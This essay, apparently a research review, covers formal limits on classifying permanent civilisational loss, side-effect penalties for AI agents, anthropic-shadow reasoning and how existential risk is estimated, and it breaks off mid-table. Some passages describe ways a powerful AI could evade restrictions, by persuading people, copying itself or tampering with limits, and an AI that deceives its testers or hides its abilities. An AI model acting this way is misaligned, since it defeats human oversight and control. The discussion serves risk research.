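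Let *K*(*C*) be the length in bits of the shortest program for the classifier *C*. The history that defeats *C* has a short recipe. Run *C* on endless zeros and note where it stops. If it answered "catastrophe", continue with ones from there, and otherwise with zeros. The recipe consists of a copy of *C* and a fixed number of extra instructions, so the prior gives this history a probability of at least some constant times $2^{-K(C)}$. Since *C* misjudges it,

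$$\text{error}(C)\ \ge\ c\cdot 2^{-K(C)}$$

The constant *c* is positive and depends on the choice of universal computer, but not on the classifier.

This is an extremely weak bound. A classifier of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of plain text, must have an error of at least about $2^{-1000}$, or $10^{-301}$, up to the constant. Any serious classifier would be far longer, so its bound would be even lower. Short programs can also read a very long way, because an instruction such as "stop after $10^{100}$ years" takes few characters to write. A classifier with that instruction would wrongly call ruin endless only if recovery came after that time.

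But a low minimum error does not mean that a good classifier can be built. A program that looked up its answers in a long table of coin flips would have a huge *K*(*C*) and therefore a tiny minimum error, yet it would be useless.

Good classifiers exist in the mathematical sense. By Lévy's zero–one law, a standard theorem of probability, the probability of permanent loss given the history so far approaches 1 as the record grows if the loss is permanent, and 0 if it isn't. The exceptions have a total probability of zero. So for any error rate above zero, a classifier that reads enough years of history and reports the likelier answer will be wrong less often than that. The theorem doesn't give the number of years needed, and no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so we can't build the classifier this way.

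The same prior is much better at predicting one year at a time. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states the classical result. If a program of *k* bits generates an endless history, the probabilities that the prior gives to the wrong digit each year add up to at most *k* ln 2 plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit program this is about 693 plus the constant, so the predictor can be badly wrong in only a limited number of years. If a civilisation has fallen for good, the probability the predictor gives to a recovery in the next year approaches zero, but the predictor can never rule out a later recovery.

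### What the hard cases require

The post's other result is about the information an accurate classifier must contain. It relies on Chaitin's constant, Ω, the probability that a universal computer eventually stops when it runs a program generated by coin flips.

*Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* explains why the binary digits of Ω contain so much information. Suppose you have the first *N* digits. Run all possible programs in parallel, and each time one stops, add its probability to a running total. Eventually the total agrees with Ω in its first *N* digits. After that, no other program of *N* bits or fewer can stop, because it would add at least $2^{-N}$ and push the total above the true value. You can therefore use the *N* digits to determine which programs of up to *N* bits halt. No program much shorter than *N* bits can produce these digits, so they are incompressible.

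Permanent loss is harder to decide than halting, because a loss is permanent only if every year after some point is bad, while a program halts if it stops at any single step. The post therefore uses a stronger version of Ω, defined for an imaginary computer that can look up the answer to any ordinary halting question. Whether a program on this computer halts has the same logical form as whether a loss is permanent. The post assumes that questions about permanent loss are general enough to express all such halting questions, so that each program corresponds to a simulated civilisation whose ruin is permanent if and only if the program halts.

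Suppose a classifier is right about every civilisation that corresponds to a program of up to *n* bits. Its answers show which of those programs stop. According to the post, this gives the first *n* digits of the stronger constant, so the classifier must contain about *n* incompressible bits.

The last step needs a correction. The answers give only the contribution to the constant from programs of up to *n* bits, and the contributions from longer programs can together change digits before the *n*th. Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, studied the conversion between answers and digits for ordinary Ω. According to Barmpalias's summary, the answers for all programs of up to *n* bits give only about *n* − 2 log *n* digits, or about 980 when *n* is 1,000 and logarithms are to base 2. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, finding all the halting programs of up to 84 bits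 for one particular computer gave 64 exact digits. The same correction should work for the stronger constant, which would leave the post's claim nearly intact.

The two results fit together. Misjudging a history that an *n*-bit program generates adds at least about $2^{-n}$ to a classifier's error, so a classifier with a smaller error must be right about all such histories. Each halving of the error thus takes roughly one more incompressible bit, as claimed in the post. An error of one in a million corresponds to only about 20 bits, which may well be fewer than the constants the proof leaves out.

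"Uncomputable" here means that no program prints all the digits of Ω. For any finite stretch of them, there is still a program that simply prints that stretch. The difficulty is knowing which stretch is correct, and people can sometimes find out, as they did for the 64 digits.

The post concludes that anyone who defines permanent loss faces an "impossibility triangle". They must accept ambiguity, by choosing a simple definition that misjudges many futures, or fragility, by choosing a complex one whose extra bits come from their own way of seeing the world, or some of both. The bounds do not force this choice on any practical scale. Both problems may be real, but for the reasons given by Greaves and by Cremer and Kemp, which concern values and thresholds. Incompressible bits are required for histories constructed to encode halting questions, and the post does not show that humanity's likely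 futures are among them.

### If the world is finite

The proofs work only if the future never ends and the simulation has unlimited memory. The post cites recent papers suggesting that the universe, or the world after advanced AI, is computationally universal, and says in a footnote that language models with added memory probably are too. But a machine is strictly universal only if its memory can grow without limit.

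If the simulated world instead has a finite number of possible states, and each state determines the next, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same loop forever. A program can always find the right answer in finite time by running the simulation until a state recurs and checking whether the loop contains a good year. If it doesn't, the loss is permanent.

The simulation can also take absurdly long. A world described by only 300 bits has $2^{300}$ possible states, or about $2\times10^{90}$, and the simulation might pass through most of them before it repeats. Permanence is therefore decidable in a finite world, but not necessarily practical to decide. The remaining obstacle is the size of the calculation, and engineers handle many problems of this kind by simplifying them.

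The chance of a permanent loss can be easy to calculate in a simplified model. Suppose a ruined civilisation has a 1% chance each year of recovering and a 2% chance of dying out, and otherwise stays as it is. The probability that it dies out before it recovers is two-thirds. If the model has more states, a program can find every state from which recovery is impossible, then solve a set of linear equations for the chance of ending up in one of them.

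A finite future causes a different problem for the post's formula. If humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, as Greaves points out, every possible history has a year after which recovery never comes. The formula is then true of every history, so a program that always printed "catastrophe" would always be right. The formula cannot distinguish extinction in 2100 from extinction after a billion good years, because it ignores everything before the final ruin. To distinguish them, it would need either a date or a comparison with how long the future could have lasted.

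### If some recoveries are impossible

The proof that every classifier errs also assumes that the second history, in which the civilisation recovers just after the classifier stops reading, could occur. Bollig gives a simple example of a system with no such history. The system outputs *p* for a while, then either *r* or *e* exactly once, and then *p* for ever. Somebody who knows this and is watching for an *e* can stop as soon as either letter appears, because no *e* can follow an *r*.

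Most models contain no way for humanity to return once nobody is alive, so a program can recognise extinction as permanent in the first year without survivors. Greaves notes that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity, but a classifier that ignored this possibility would lose very little accuracy. A dictatorship is harder to judge, because nothing observable marks the moment after which nobody could overthrow it. A program could still classify the regime as permanent if its model of politics implied that, but the classification would only be as reliable as the model.

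The programmers of a simulation also have its source code, so a classifier could read that instead of waiting to see what happens. But no such classifier can be right about every simulation. A simulated civilisation could stay in ruins while some program runs in the background, and recover for good if that program stops. A classifier that could always tell whether such a civilisation recovers would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

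That rules out a method that works for every simulation, but some simulations are easy to decide. Suppose a civilisation in ruins enjoys one good year each time its computer finds another prime number. Its ruin is never permanent, because Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and a program can check that proof quickly. If the computer instead looks for pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, the ruin is permanent only if there is a last such pair, a question mathematicians could not settle for well over a century. Yet the two simulations have almost the same source code. Anyone who claims that humanity's future is undecidable would have to show that it resembles the hard cases, not just that hard cases exist.

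### A probability without a verdict

According to the post, a program can't produce a percentage unless it can label each simulated future 1 or 0. This is true of the post's method of running many simulations and counting the catastrophes, but there are other methods.

Suppose a ruined civilisation has a 1% chance of recovering in the first year, and each year of failure halves the chance for the next. Once it recovers, it stays recovered. The probability that it never recovers is

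$$(1-0.01)(1-0.005)(1-0.0025)\cdots\approx 0.980$$

A program can compute this product to any desired precision, but no finite record can prove that the ruin is permanent, because the chance of recovery in the next year is never zero. After ten years of ruin, the chance that recovery will ever come is about 0.002%. A program that reported this probability would be more useful than one that answered only yes or no.

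Not every probability of this kind is computable. Barmpalias discusses the probability that a universal computer with access to an endless sequence of coin flips gives an answer for every possible input. Like the question of permanent loss, this property combines "for all" with "there is". Its probability is a definite number, but no program can compute it to arbitrary precision. A more complicated property can have a simpler probability. For some such computers, the probability of producing a computable endless output is exactly 1/2, although that property uses three quantifiers. The difficulty of deciding an event in individual cases therefore doesn't determine how hard its probability is to compute.

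Greaves's preferred definition requires only probabilities of this kind, so a program applying it to a takeover does not have to establish whether the regime will last forever.

### People read finite histories too

The argument with the two histories applies to people as well as programs. A historian who declares a civilisation lost after 500 years of ruins can make the same mistake, and greater wisdom would not help, because the records up to that point are identical. People would have an advantage only if they knew something about the endless future that they couldn't give to a program, and the post gives no example of this.

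### No recovery within *T* years

The obvious fix is to replace "never recovers" with "does not recover within *T* years". *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) discusses a similar case in engineering, where no finite observation can confirm or refute that a system eventually grants every request. The paper notes that safety-critical systems nearly always have deadlines set by physics, and a monitor can report when a system has missed its deadline.

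Writing a horizon *T* into the definition is less of a concession than it seems. If each year's record has only finitely many possible values, a classifier that always stops provably never reads beyond some fixed number of years, whatever the history. It therefore already has a horizon, and stating *T* lets other people see that horizon and argue about it.

People could disagree about whether a loss is permanent because the answer depends on how long they allow for recovery. If a ruined civilisation has a 0.1% chance of recovering each year, the chance that it doesn't recover is about 37% within 1,000 years, about 0.005% within 10,000 years, and zero over an endless future. Physics determines the deadline for an aircraft's controls, but it doesn't give an equally clear deadline for rebuilding a civilisation, so somebody has to choose one.

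Greaves's definition suggests how to choose *T*. Suppose humanity could otherwise expect a million equally good years, and years of ruin are worth nothing. A dark age of 1,000 years would then remove a thousandth of the expected value, which is terrible for those who live through it but far from an existential catastrophe on her definition. If α is 0.9, ruin would have to last more than 900,000 years to qualify. Nobody can reliably simulate a civilisation for that long. A much shorter *T* is practical, but it is a proxy, and its usefulness depends on whether civilisations that fail to recover within, say, 1,000 years tend not to recover later.

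The test also misses a civilisation that recovers after 50 years, does well for ten and then collapses for good. A program could restart the clock at every collapse and confirm that *T* consecutive years of ruin had occurred. But it could never rule them out unless the simulation also had an end date, because another collapse could come later.

### Measuring lost options

Researchers who wanted AI agents to avoid irreversible damage measured which states of the world an agent could still reach, rather than waiting to see whether a loss lasted. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) gave the example of a robot whose quickest route across a room would break a vase, which its programmers forgot to tell it to avoid. Forbidding all irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop a robot from making an omelette,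 which requires breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, so that it would take irreversible actions only when the benefit outweighed the penalty.

To define the penalty they needed a measure of how easily one state can lead to another. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

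Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If γ equals 1, *R* is the highest probability of ever reaching *y* under any policy. If γ is less than 1, slower routes count for less. With γ at 0.99 per year, a recovery that takes a century counts for 0.37 and one that takes a millennium counts for about 0.00004, so the discount works like a gradual version of *T*.

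An agent that pays a penalty for making its starting point unreachable has a bad incentive. Once it has done one irreversible thing the penalty is at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all the states in the model:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

The agent is in state *s*, the baseline for comparison is *s′*, and *S* is the set of all states. The penalty grows as more states become harder to reach.

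The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated conveyor belts. In one, a dish of sushi travels towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because a dish that somebody has eaten can't be restored. In the other, a vase is about to fall off the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent rescues the vase for the reward and then puts it back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. They got the best results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and simulating what would follow from each. With that baseline, relative reachability avoided all the bad incentives they tested for, though they did not claim to have solved the problem.

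They also tested attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues had proposed. It measures how well the agent could pursue each of a set of goals:

$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|$$

The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains reward functions, each representing a possible goal, and $V_r$ is the most time-discounted reward the agent could collect by pursuing goal *r* from then on. This measure did equally well in the same experiments.

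These measures could be applied to humanity if its "potential" is treated as a set of reachable states, but they need a finite model that lists the states and how each leads to the next. With such a model, a program can work out whether a route back exists without waiting to see whether anybody takes it, so the endless future is not an obstacle. The experiments used small grids, and nobody has such a model of civilisation.

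Relative reachability also treats every state as equally important. In a model with ten reachable states, an event that rules out five states differing only in the colour of public buildings scores 0.5, while an event that rules out the only state in which people govern themselves scores 0.1. Giving the states different weights would fix this, but the weights would then serve the same purpose as Greaves's value function.

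Attainable utility also depends on a similar choice, because somebody has to pick the set of goals. In the form above, it penalises every change, including improvements. A vaccine that helped people achieve almost any goal would score as a large side effect. Krakovna and colleagues note that one can count only the decreases. That would clearly be better for measuring existential risk.

Both measures assume the best possible policy from each state onwards. Ord similarly defines potential by humanity's best course of action, and Greaves's objection to that definition applies here too. If *R* describes what all of humanity could do together, a dictatorship that everyone could overthrow tomorrow destroys almost no options, even if fear makes an uprising very unlikely. If *R* describes what one dissident could do, the takeover still destroys few options, because nearly everything was already out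 of reach.

Finally, these measures were designed to assess an agent's actions, so they compare the world with one in which the agent did nothing. If an asteroid wipes out humanity and the agent did not cause the impact, the same loss occurs in both worlds, so the penalty is zero.

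## Whether evidence can fix the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of existential catastrophe, including a deadline for recovery and a value function, they would still need a probability. People who disagree about a coin's bias will come to agree after enough tosses, and telescope observations can settle disagreements about an asteroid in much the same way. According to *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, evidence can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, because theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety both predict the uneventful past. This is true of some pairs of theories, but others make different predictions about things people can observe long before any catastrophe.

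### What a quiet record shows

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two theories. Odds are a ratio of probabilities, so a probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. For theories *A* and *B* and evidence *E*,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if *A* is true than if *B* is true. If the evidence is equally probable under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

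Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year under theory *A* and 0.01% under theory *B*, and ten years pass without one. The probability of ten quiet years is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904, under *A* and $0.9999^{10}$, or about 0.999, under *B*, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.905. A person who gave *A* a probability of 50% now gives it 47.5%, and a second person who gave it 1% now gives it about 0.9%. If they average over the two theories, the first puts the chance of a catastrophe next year at 0.48% and the second at 0.019%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 25, as they did before the ten years passed.

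A longer record of a thousand quiet years would give a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 21,000, which would overwhelm most priors. The post claims that a thousand years of safe AI development would not overwhelm the priors, but this requires a different pair of theories. For example, both theories might rule out a catastrophe until somebody builds a machine that outperforms people at everything, after which one gives a 50% chance of catastrophe and the other 1%. Each safe year before that machine exists is equally probable under both theories, so the likelihood ratio stays at exactly 1 however many years pass. The post calls this "evidential screening".

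The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore evidence against a danger that has been present all along, but not against one that has yet to begin. Many natural dangers have been present throughout human history. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) discusses a 2019 calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who took *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old. Surviving that long is about a million times more probable if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000. The record for new technologies is far shorter. Even if nuclear weapons had carried a 1% annual risk of ending civilisation, civilisation would have had a 45% chance of surviving 80 years.

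### Whether survivors can trust their own record

These calculations count our survival as evidence. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because nobody could have observed the alternative. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, worked through the case of one huge volcanic eruption, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to other natural catastrophes. Let *P* be the probability that the eruption happens in a given period and *Q* the probability that humanity survives it. Among histories that contain survivors, the probability of an eruption is

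$$P(\text{eruption}\mid\text{survival})=\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If there were 1,000 planets with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, eruptions would strike 500 of them and leave survivors on 50. Together with the 500 unharmed planets, 550 would have observers, and only 50 of those, or 9.1%, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. With *Q* at 0.1, this factor approaches 10 for very rare eruptions, and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in past frequencies when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

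They call the region of unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow". Their examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. Nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because after such an impact nobody would be here to look. They recommend evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. Knowledge of the stars near the Sun, for example, can show that a destructive encounter with one is very unlikely, and telescope searches for asteroids have become more important than counting craters.

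If this argument is right, the ten quiet years in the earlier example don't favor either theory. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone still alive will look back on ten quiet years whichever theory is true. The likelihood ratio would then be 1 instead of 0.905, and evidential screening would apply to every deadly hazard.

Thomas argues that the factor of 5.5 applies to a different problem from the one a geologist faces. The calculation starts from a known *P* and gives the frequency that survivors should expect to find, whereas a geologist knows the frequency and wants to infer *P*. Survival itself is evidence that *P* is low, and this exactly cancels the bias in the survivors' record.

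The cancellation is easy to check with numbers. Suppose *Q* is 0.1, and a geologist finds one eruption in eleven equal periods. The geologist is comparing a theory in which the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 with one in which it is 1/11.

| Evidence | Favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| Only one eruption occurred, given that humanity survived | 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
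| Both together | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

Anyone who looks only at the middle row will conclude that the record understates the danger. The combined ratio of 72 to 1 is exactly what the geologist would get by treating the eruptions as ordinary coin tosses and ignoring the question of survival. A more general formula in the paper by Ćirković and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They give the probability of surviving *N* periods with *k* disasters as

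$$\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}(1-\beta)^k$$

where α is the chance of a disaster in each period and β the chance that it is lethal. The factor containing β does not contain α, so the lethality of disasters has no effect on which α best fits a given record. The best fit is always the observed frequency, *k*/*N*.

An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes the same point with a kind of catastrophe that kills nobody but may permanently turn the sky green. People under a blue sky tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest, but once they have counted them, the colour of the sky gives no further information about the rate. The post also uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, and survives the first round. Players who always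 keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds in about half of games, while those who always switch survive both about once in 1,000.

In a comment on that post, a defender of the shadow argued that our calculations should take survival as given because we only ever see worlds in which we survived, but later withdrew the argument. Thomas responds to the same idea by imagining a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. Only the Martian could have seen humanity die out, but we both now have the same information about Earth's eruptions, so we should draw the same conclusion about how often they happen.

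Thomas expects some people to dispute his premise that we should trust ordinary chances even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. Suppose you know only that you are somebody in a world of either 10 people or 100, and then learn that you are Jacob, who exists in both. You are ten times as likely to be Jacob in the smaller world, so learning who you are seems to be evidence for a world with fewer people. Such reasoning can bring back something like the anthropic shadow. According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, it does so fully only if there are very many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves solely with observers at the same point in their planet's history. Nobody knows what "the same point" would mean for aliens. Bostrom, a co-author of the 2010 paper, has argued elsewhere that such conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice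 of comparison group.

The dispute affects several published estimates. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom considered disasters that could destroy Earth or even the observable universe. They did not count Earth's survival as direct evidence that such disasters are rare, and instead derived a limit on their rate from the times at which habitable planets form. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that a species may need a long time to become able to study its own past, so any species that can do so will find a long record of survival. If this takes the full 200,000 years that humans have existed, their corrected calculation gives no information about the extinction rate. Thomas objects that the correction assumes humans survived long enough to become observers, when that survival is itself strong evidence of a low rate. Including that evidence restores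 the original estimate.

Thomas seems to be right. Once the frequency is known, the formulas need no correction for the anthropic shadow, unless one adopts a special view about how observers should reason about their own existence. The long human record therefore remains good evidence about natural hazards.

### Theories that fit the same past

Evidential screening is still a problem for dangers that have not begun. The post describes it with a term from econometrics, where a quantity is "point-identified" if enough data would narrow it to a single value and "partially identified" if even unlimited data would leave a range. The economist Charles Manski developed the idea of partial identification. Suppose 80% of the people surveyed answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of those say yes. The share of the whole group that would say yes is between 48% and 68%, because the people who didn't answer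 could all have said no or all have said yes. A larger survey with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. A single figure requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

Evidence can fix an asteroid's impact probability at a single value, even if no asteroid of that kind has ever hit Earth, because each measurement of its position bears directly on whether it will. In February 2025, five days of observations cut the odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth by a factor of about 800. In the example with annual hazards of 1% and 0.01%, it would take almost 700 years without a catastrophe to shift the odds between the two hazards by the same factor.

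For the two theories about the machine that outperforms people, the range runs from 1% to 50%, and waiting does not narrow it. Any single figure within that range depends on the prior. The post compares a person's framework to a programming language, in which some theories are short to state and others long. Under the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit in a theory's shortest description halves its probability. Suppose theory *A* takes 100 bits and theory *B* takes 110 in one language, and the lengths are reversed in another. The prior odds then favour *A* by 1,024 to 1 in the first language and *B* by the same ratio in the second.

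If *A* and *B* are the theories with annual hazards of 1% and 0.01%, then after ten quiet years a user of one language puts next year's risk at 1.0% and a user of the other puts it at 0.011%. Their estimates lie near opposite ends of the range, even though both have the same evidence and reason perfectly. According to the post, even with a large number of moderate theories, a change of language can shift the average by making a whole group of high-risk theories simpler and a whole group of low-risk theories more complicated.

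The disagreement is limited because a theory's description in one language can't be longer than its description in the other plus a program that translates between them. If the translation programs for the two directions total 20 bits, the two sets of odds can differ by a factor of at most $2^{20}$, or about a million. In the example they differ by exactly that much.

However, nobody has measured the length of such a translator for two real worldviews, and people don't set their priors by counting bits. The post illustrates its argument with Bostrom, who compared building superhuman AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who replied with a parable about an approaching asteroid. Their analogies differ, but this example doesn't show two languages producing two probabilities, because Bostrom's analysis considers risks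 of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without defending any particular figure.

### The same news with opposite effects

New evidence can also drive people further apart. In the post's example, an AI company releases a model that finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. Someone who thinks AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it raises their estimate of the risk, while someone who expects the scare to bring in regulation before more dangerous systems arrive lowers theirs. Neither is being irrational, because they have different theories about what the exploits will lead to.

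The post models the gap between two such people as a random walk, in which each observation widens or narrows it by a small step. Suppose the gap starts at 10 bits and each step is a tenth of a bit. If every observation narrows the gap, the two people agree after 100 observations. If 40% of observations widen it, they need 500 on average, and if 49% do, they need 5,000. If most observations widen the gap, they will probably never agree.

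This treats the direction of each step as a matter of luck, which seems too pessimistic. People who react in opposite ways to the same news often make different predictions that later events can test. In the example, the two people disagree about whether governments respond. If several such scares pass and no regulation follows, that should count against the optimist's theory.

### Evidence about how things work

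One commenter objected with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They know enough physics to work out what will happen, so it would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable. The commenter thought the same was true of AI. The world is full of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and people who argue about AI risk constantly appeal to it. A reasoner with unlimited patience could perhaps even simulate, atom by atom, a million civilisations building superhuman AI and count how many survived.

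The author agreed about the meteor. Those inhabitants face an unprecedented event, but ordinary observations of gravity and moving bodies have already established the mechanism. With AI, the mechanism is in dispute. Even a large amount of evidence doesn't help if both theories predict it equally well. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help either, because a reasoner that doesn't know the true laws of the world has to consider every set of laws that fits the past, and the simulations would give different results under each set.

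The reply is valid for theories that agree about everything observable so far. But the commenter argued that real theories of AI risk do not agree to that extent, and the author did not show that they do. A theory in which AI systems learn to deceive the people who test them has consequences that researchers can look for in today's systems. Its supporters could add that deception will begin only when the systems are more capable. That would protect the theory from today's evidence, but it would also make the theory longer and therefore less probable under the post's own prior.

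How much the evidence can settle depends on how fully each theory specifies a mechanism. Predicting the outcome from the mechanism takes only a short calculation for the meteor, but it may be too hard for anyone to do for AI.

### What a model of extinction by AI would need

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examined this difficulty for the hypothesis that almost any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They call it the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The hypothesis concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether such an AI could exist. Because nobody should test it by experiment, they asked what a theoretical model would need to contain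 to evaluate it.

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with the example of a rocket aimed at the Moon. Someone claims that the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still be useful for judging this argument, but it must include the Moon's motion. They applied the same test to each step of a common argument for extinction.

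| Step of the argument | What the model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Things such as humans and harm must be built out of simpler parts | A game with one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" |
| An AI with a badly specified goal has reason to take the world apart for resources | Almost anything can be altered or dismantled | Software for virtual conferences, where the furniture is inert |
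| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful AI can get around restrictions | At least one way of doing so | A model of Earth built in Minecraft |

They consider four ways the AI could get around a restriction. It could act through people or institutions, copy itself or build other machines, tamper with the restriction, or do something its designers did not foresee. In their example, a robot's owners draw a chalk circle around it and order it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of its program to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or discover an unknown way of manipulating people.

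The model's builders must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate, since otherwise we could learn nothing about the real world from its behaviour. These conditions are necessary, but a model could meet them all and still be misleading. The small simulated worlds in which Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties for side effects would fail at the first step, because a vase is a ready-made object in them.

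A rigorous theoretical result also requires that a team of outstanding experts be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for simple decision problems and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world or a perfect simulation of it, even though these two satisfy all the other conditions. Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to test the argument will be too complex to analyse. Experiments could replace proofs, but they might require increasingly powerful AI and so create the danger they were meant to measure. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to detect the risk even if it is real.

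They offer this as a possibility and do not prove it. As they acknowledge, a model that nobody can solve may still be useful for experiments. The question might also be split into parts that simpler models can handle. Researchers could study whether AI systems evade restrictions without modeling human extinction. The results would not give a probability of extinction, but they could change the relative odds of theories that differ on evasion. Experts who reason without a formal model face the same complexity and usually deal with it by ignoring most of the world.

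### Agreeing in advance on what to look for

The post's remedy is for people with rival theories to look for precursors, observable events that would have to come before the catastrophe. Its examples are an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and a new disease that spreads steadily from person to person. The rivals must agree beforehand that the event is necessary for the catastrophe, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower the estimated risk. Otherwise they could react in opposite ways, as they did to the software exploits.

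Suppose the chance of observing the precursor is 20% a year under a high-risk theory and 2% under a low-risk one. Ten years without it give a likelihood ratio of about 0.13. Someone who began with even odds would then give the high-risk theory a probability of 11.6%, compared with 47.5% after the ten quiet years in the earlier example. If the precursor appears in the first year, the ratio is 10, and the same person goes from 50% to 91%, while someone who began at 1% goes to 9%. To calculate these figures, the rivals need to say how probable the precursor is under each theory, not just agree on which theory it would support.

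Precursors can also put a direct upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe can't happen without a certain event, it can't be more probable than that event. People may have a record of similar events from which to estimate that probability, as they do for disease outbreaks.

The method works only if the precursor comes early enough to be useful. If a theory holds that an AI will hide its abilities until it can no longer be stopped, there may be nothing to observe until it is too late, and ten years without warning signs would be what the theory predicts. The theory's supporters and critics would then have to look for earlier evidence, about whether training could produce such an AI.

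## How existential risk is estimated, by people and by machines

Researchers publish estimates of existential risk despite these problems, and some estimates rest on more than opinion. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 of these estimates, covering 13 hazards. It rates each method for rigour (how well it uses the available evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility to a small research group and usefulness for policy.

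| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | very low | very low | high | very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | low | low | high | low |
| Fault trees | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Bayesian networks | high/medium | high | low | medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | high | high | very low | high |
| One person's opinion | low/medium | very low | high | low |
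| Opinion surveys | medium | low | medium | low |
| Surveys weighted by skill | low/medium | low | low | low |
| Structured discussion among experts | high/medium | medium | low | medium |
| Prediction markets | medium | low | medium | low |

In the informal ratings, adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, scores highest, but few people who study existential risk have the skills to do it. Forty-five percent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an argument.

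The best-known analytical argument, the doomsday argument, needs almost no evidence. If we live at a random moment in the history of our species, there is a 97.5% chance that we don't live in the last fortieth of that history. For a humanity that is 200,000 years old, this means a 97.5% chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years or so (200,000/39). Another version of the argument yields a 20% chance of extinction within a century. The results depend on the version chosen and on the assumption that our moment is random, and they are not based on anything we know about actual dangers. Beard and colleagues think such arguments can at most supply a prior.

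### The record of survival

Natural hazards offer much better evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, did not try to list every asteroid and volcano, because any list might leave something out. They used only the time that humans have survived. If the annual rate of natural extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is

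$$P(T\ge t)=e^{-\mu t}$$

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they treated any higher rate as practically ruled out. The upper bound is lower if older fossils are accepted as human, or if the whole genus *Homo* is counted.

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual rate that gives survival a 10% chance | Annual rate that gives it a one-in-a-million chance |
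|---|---|---|---|
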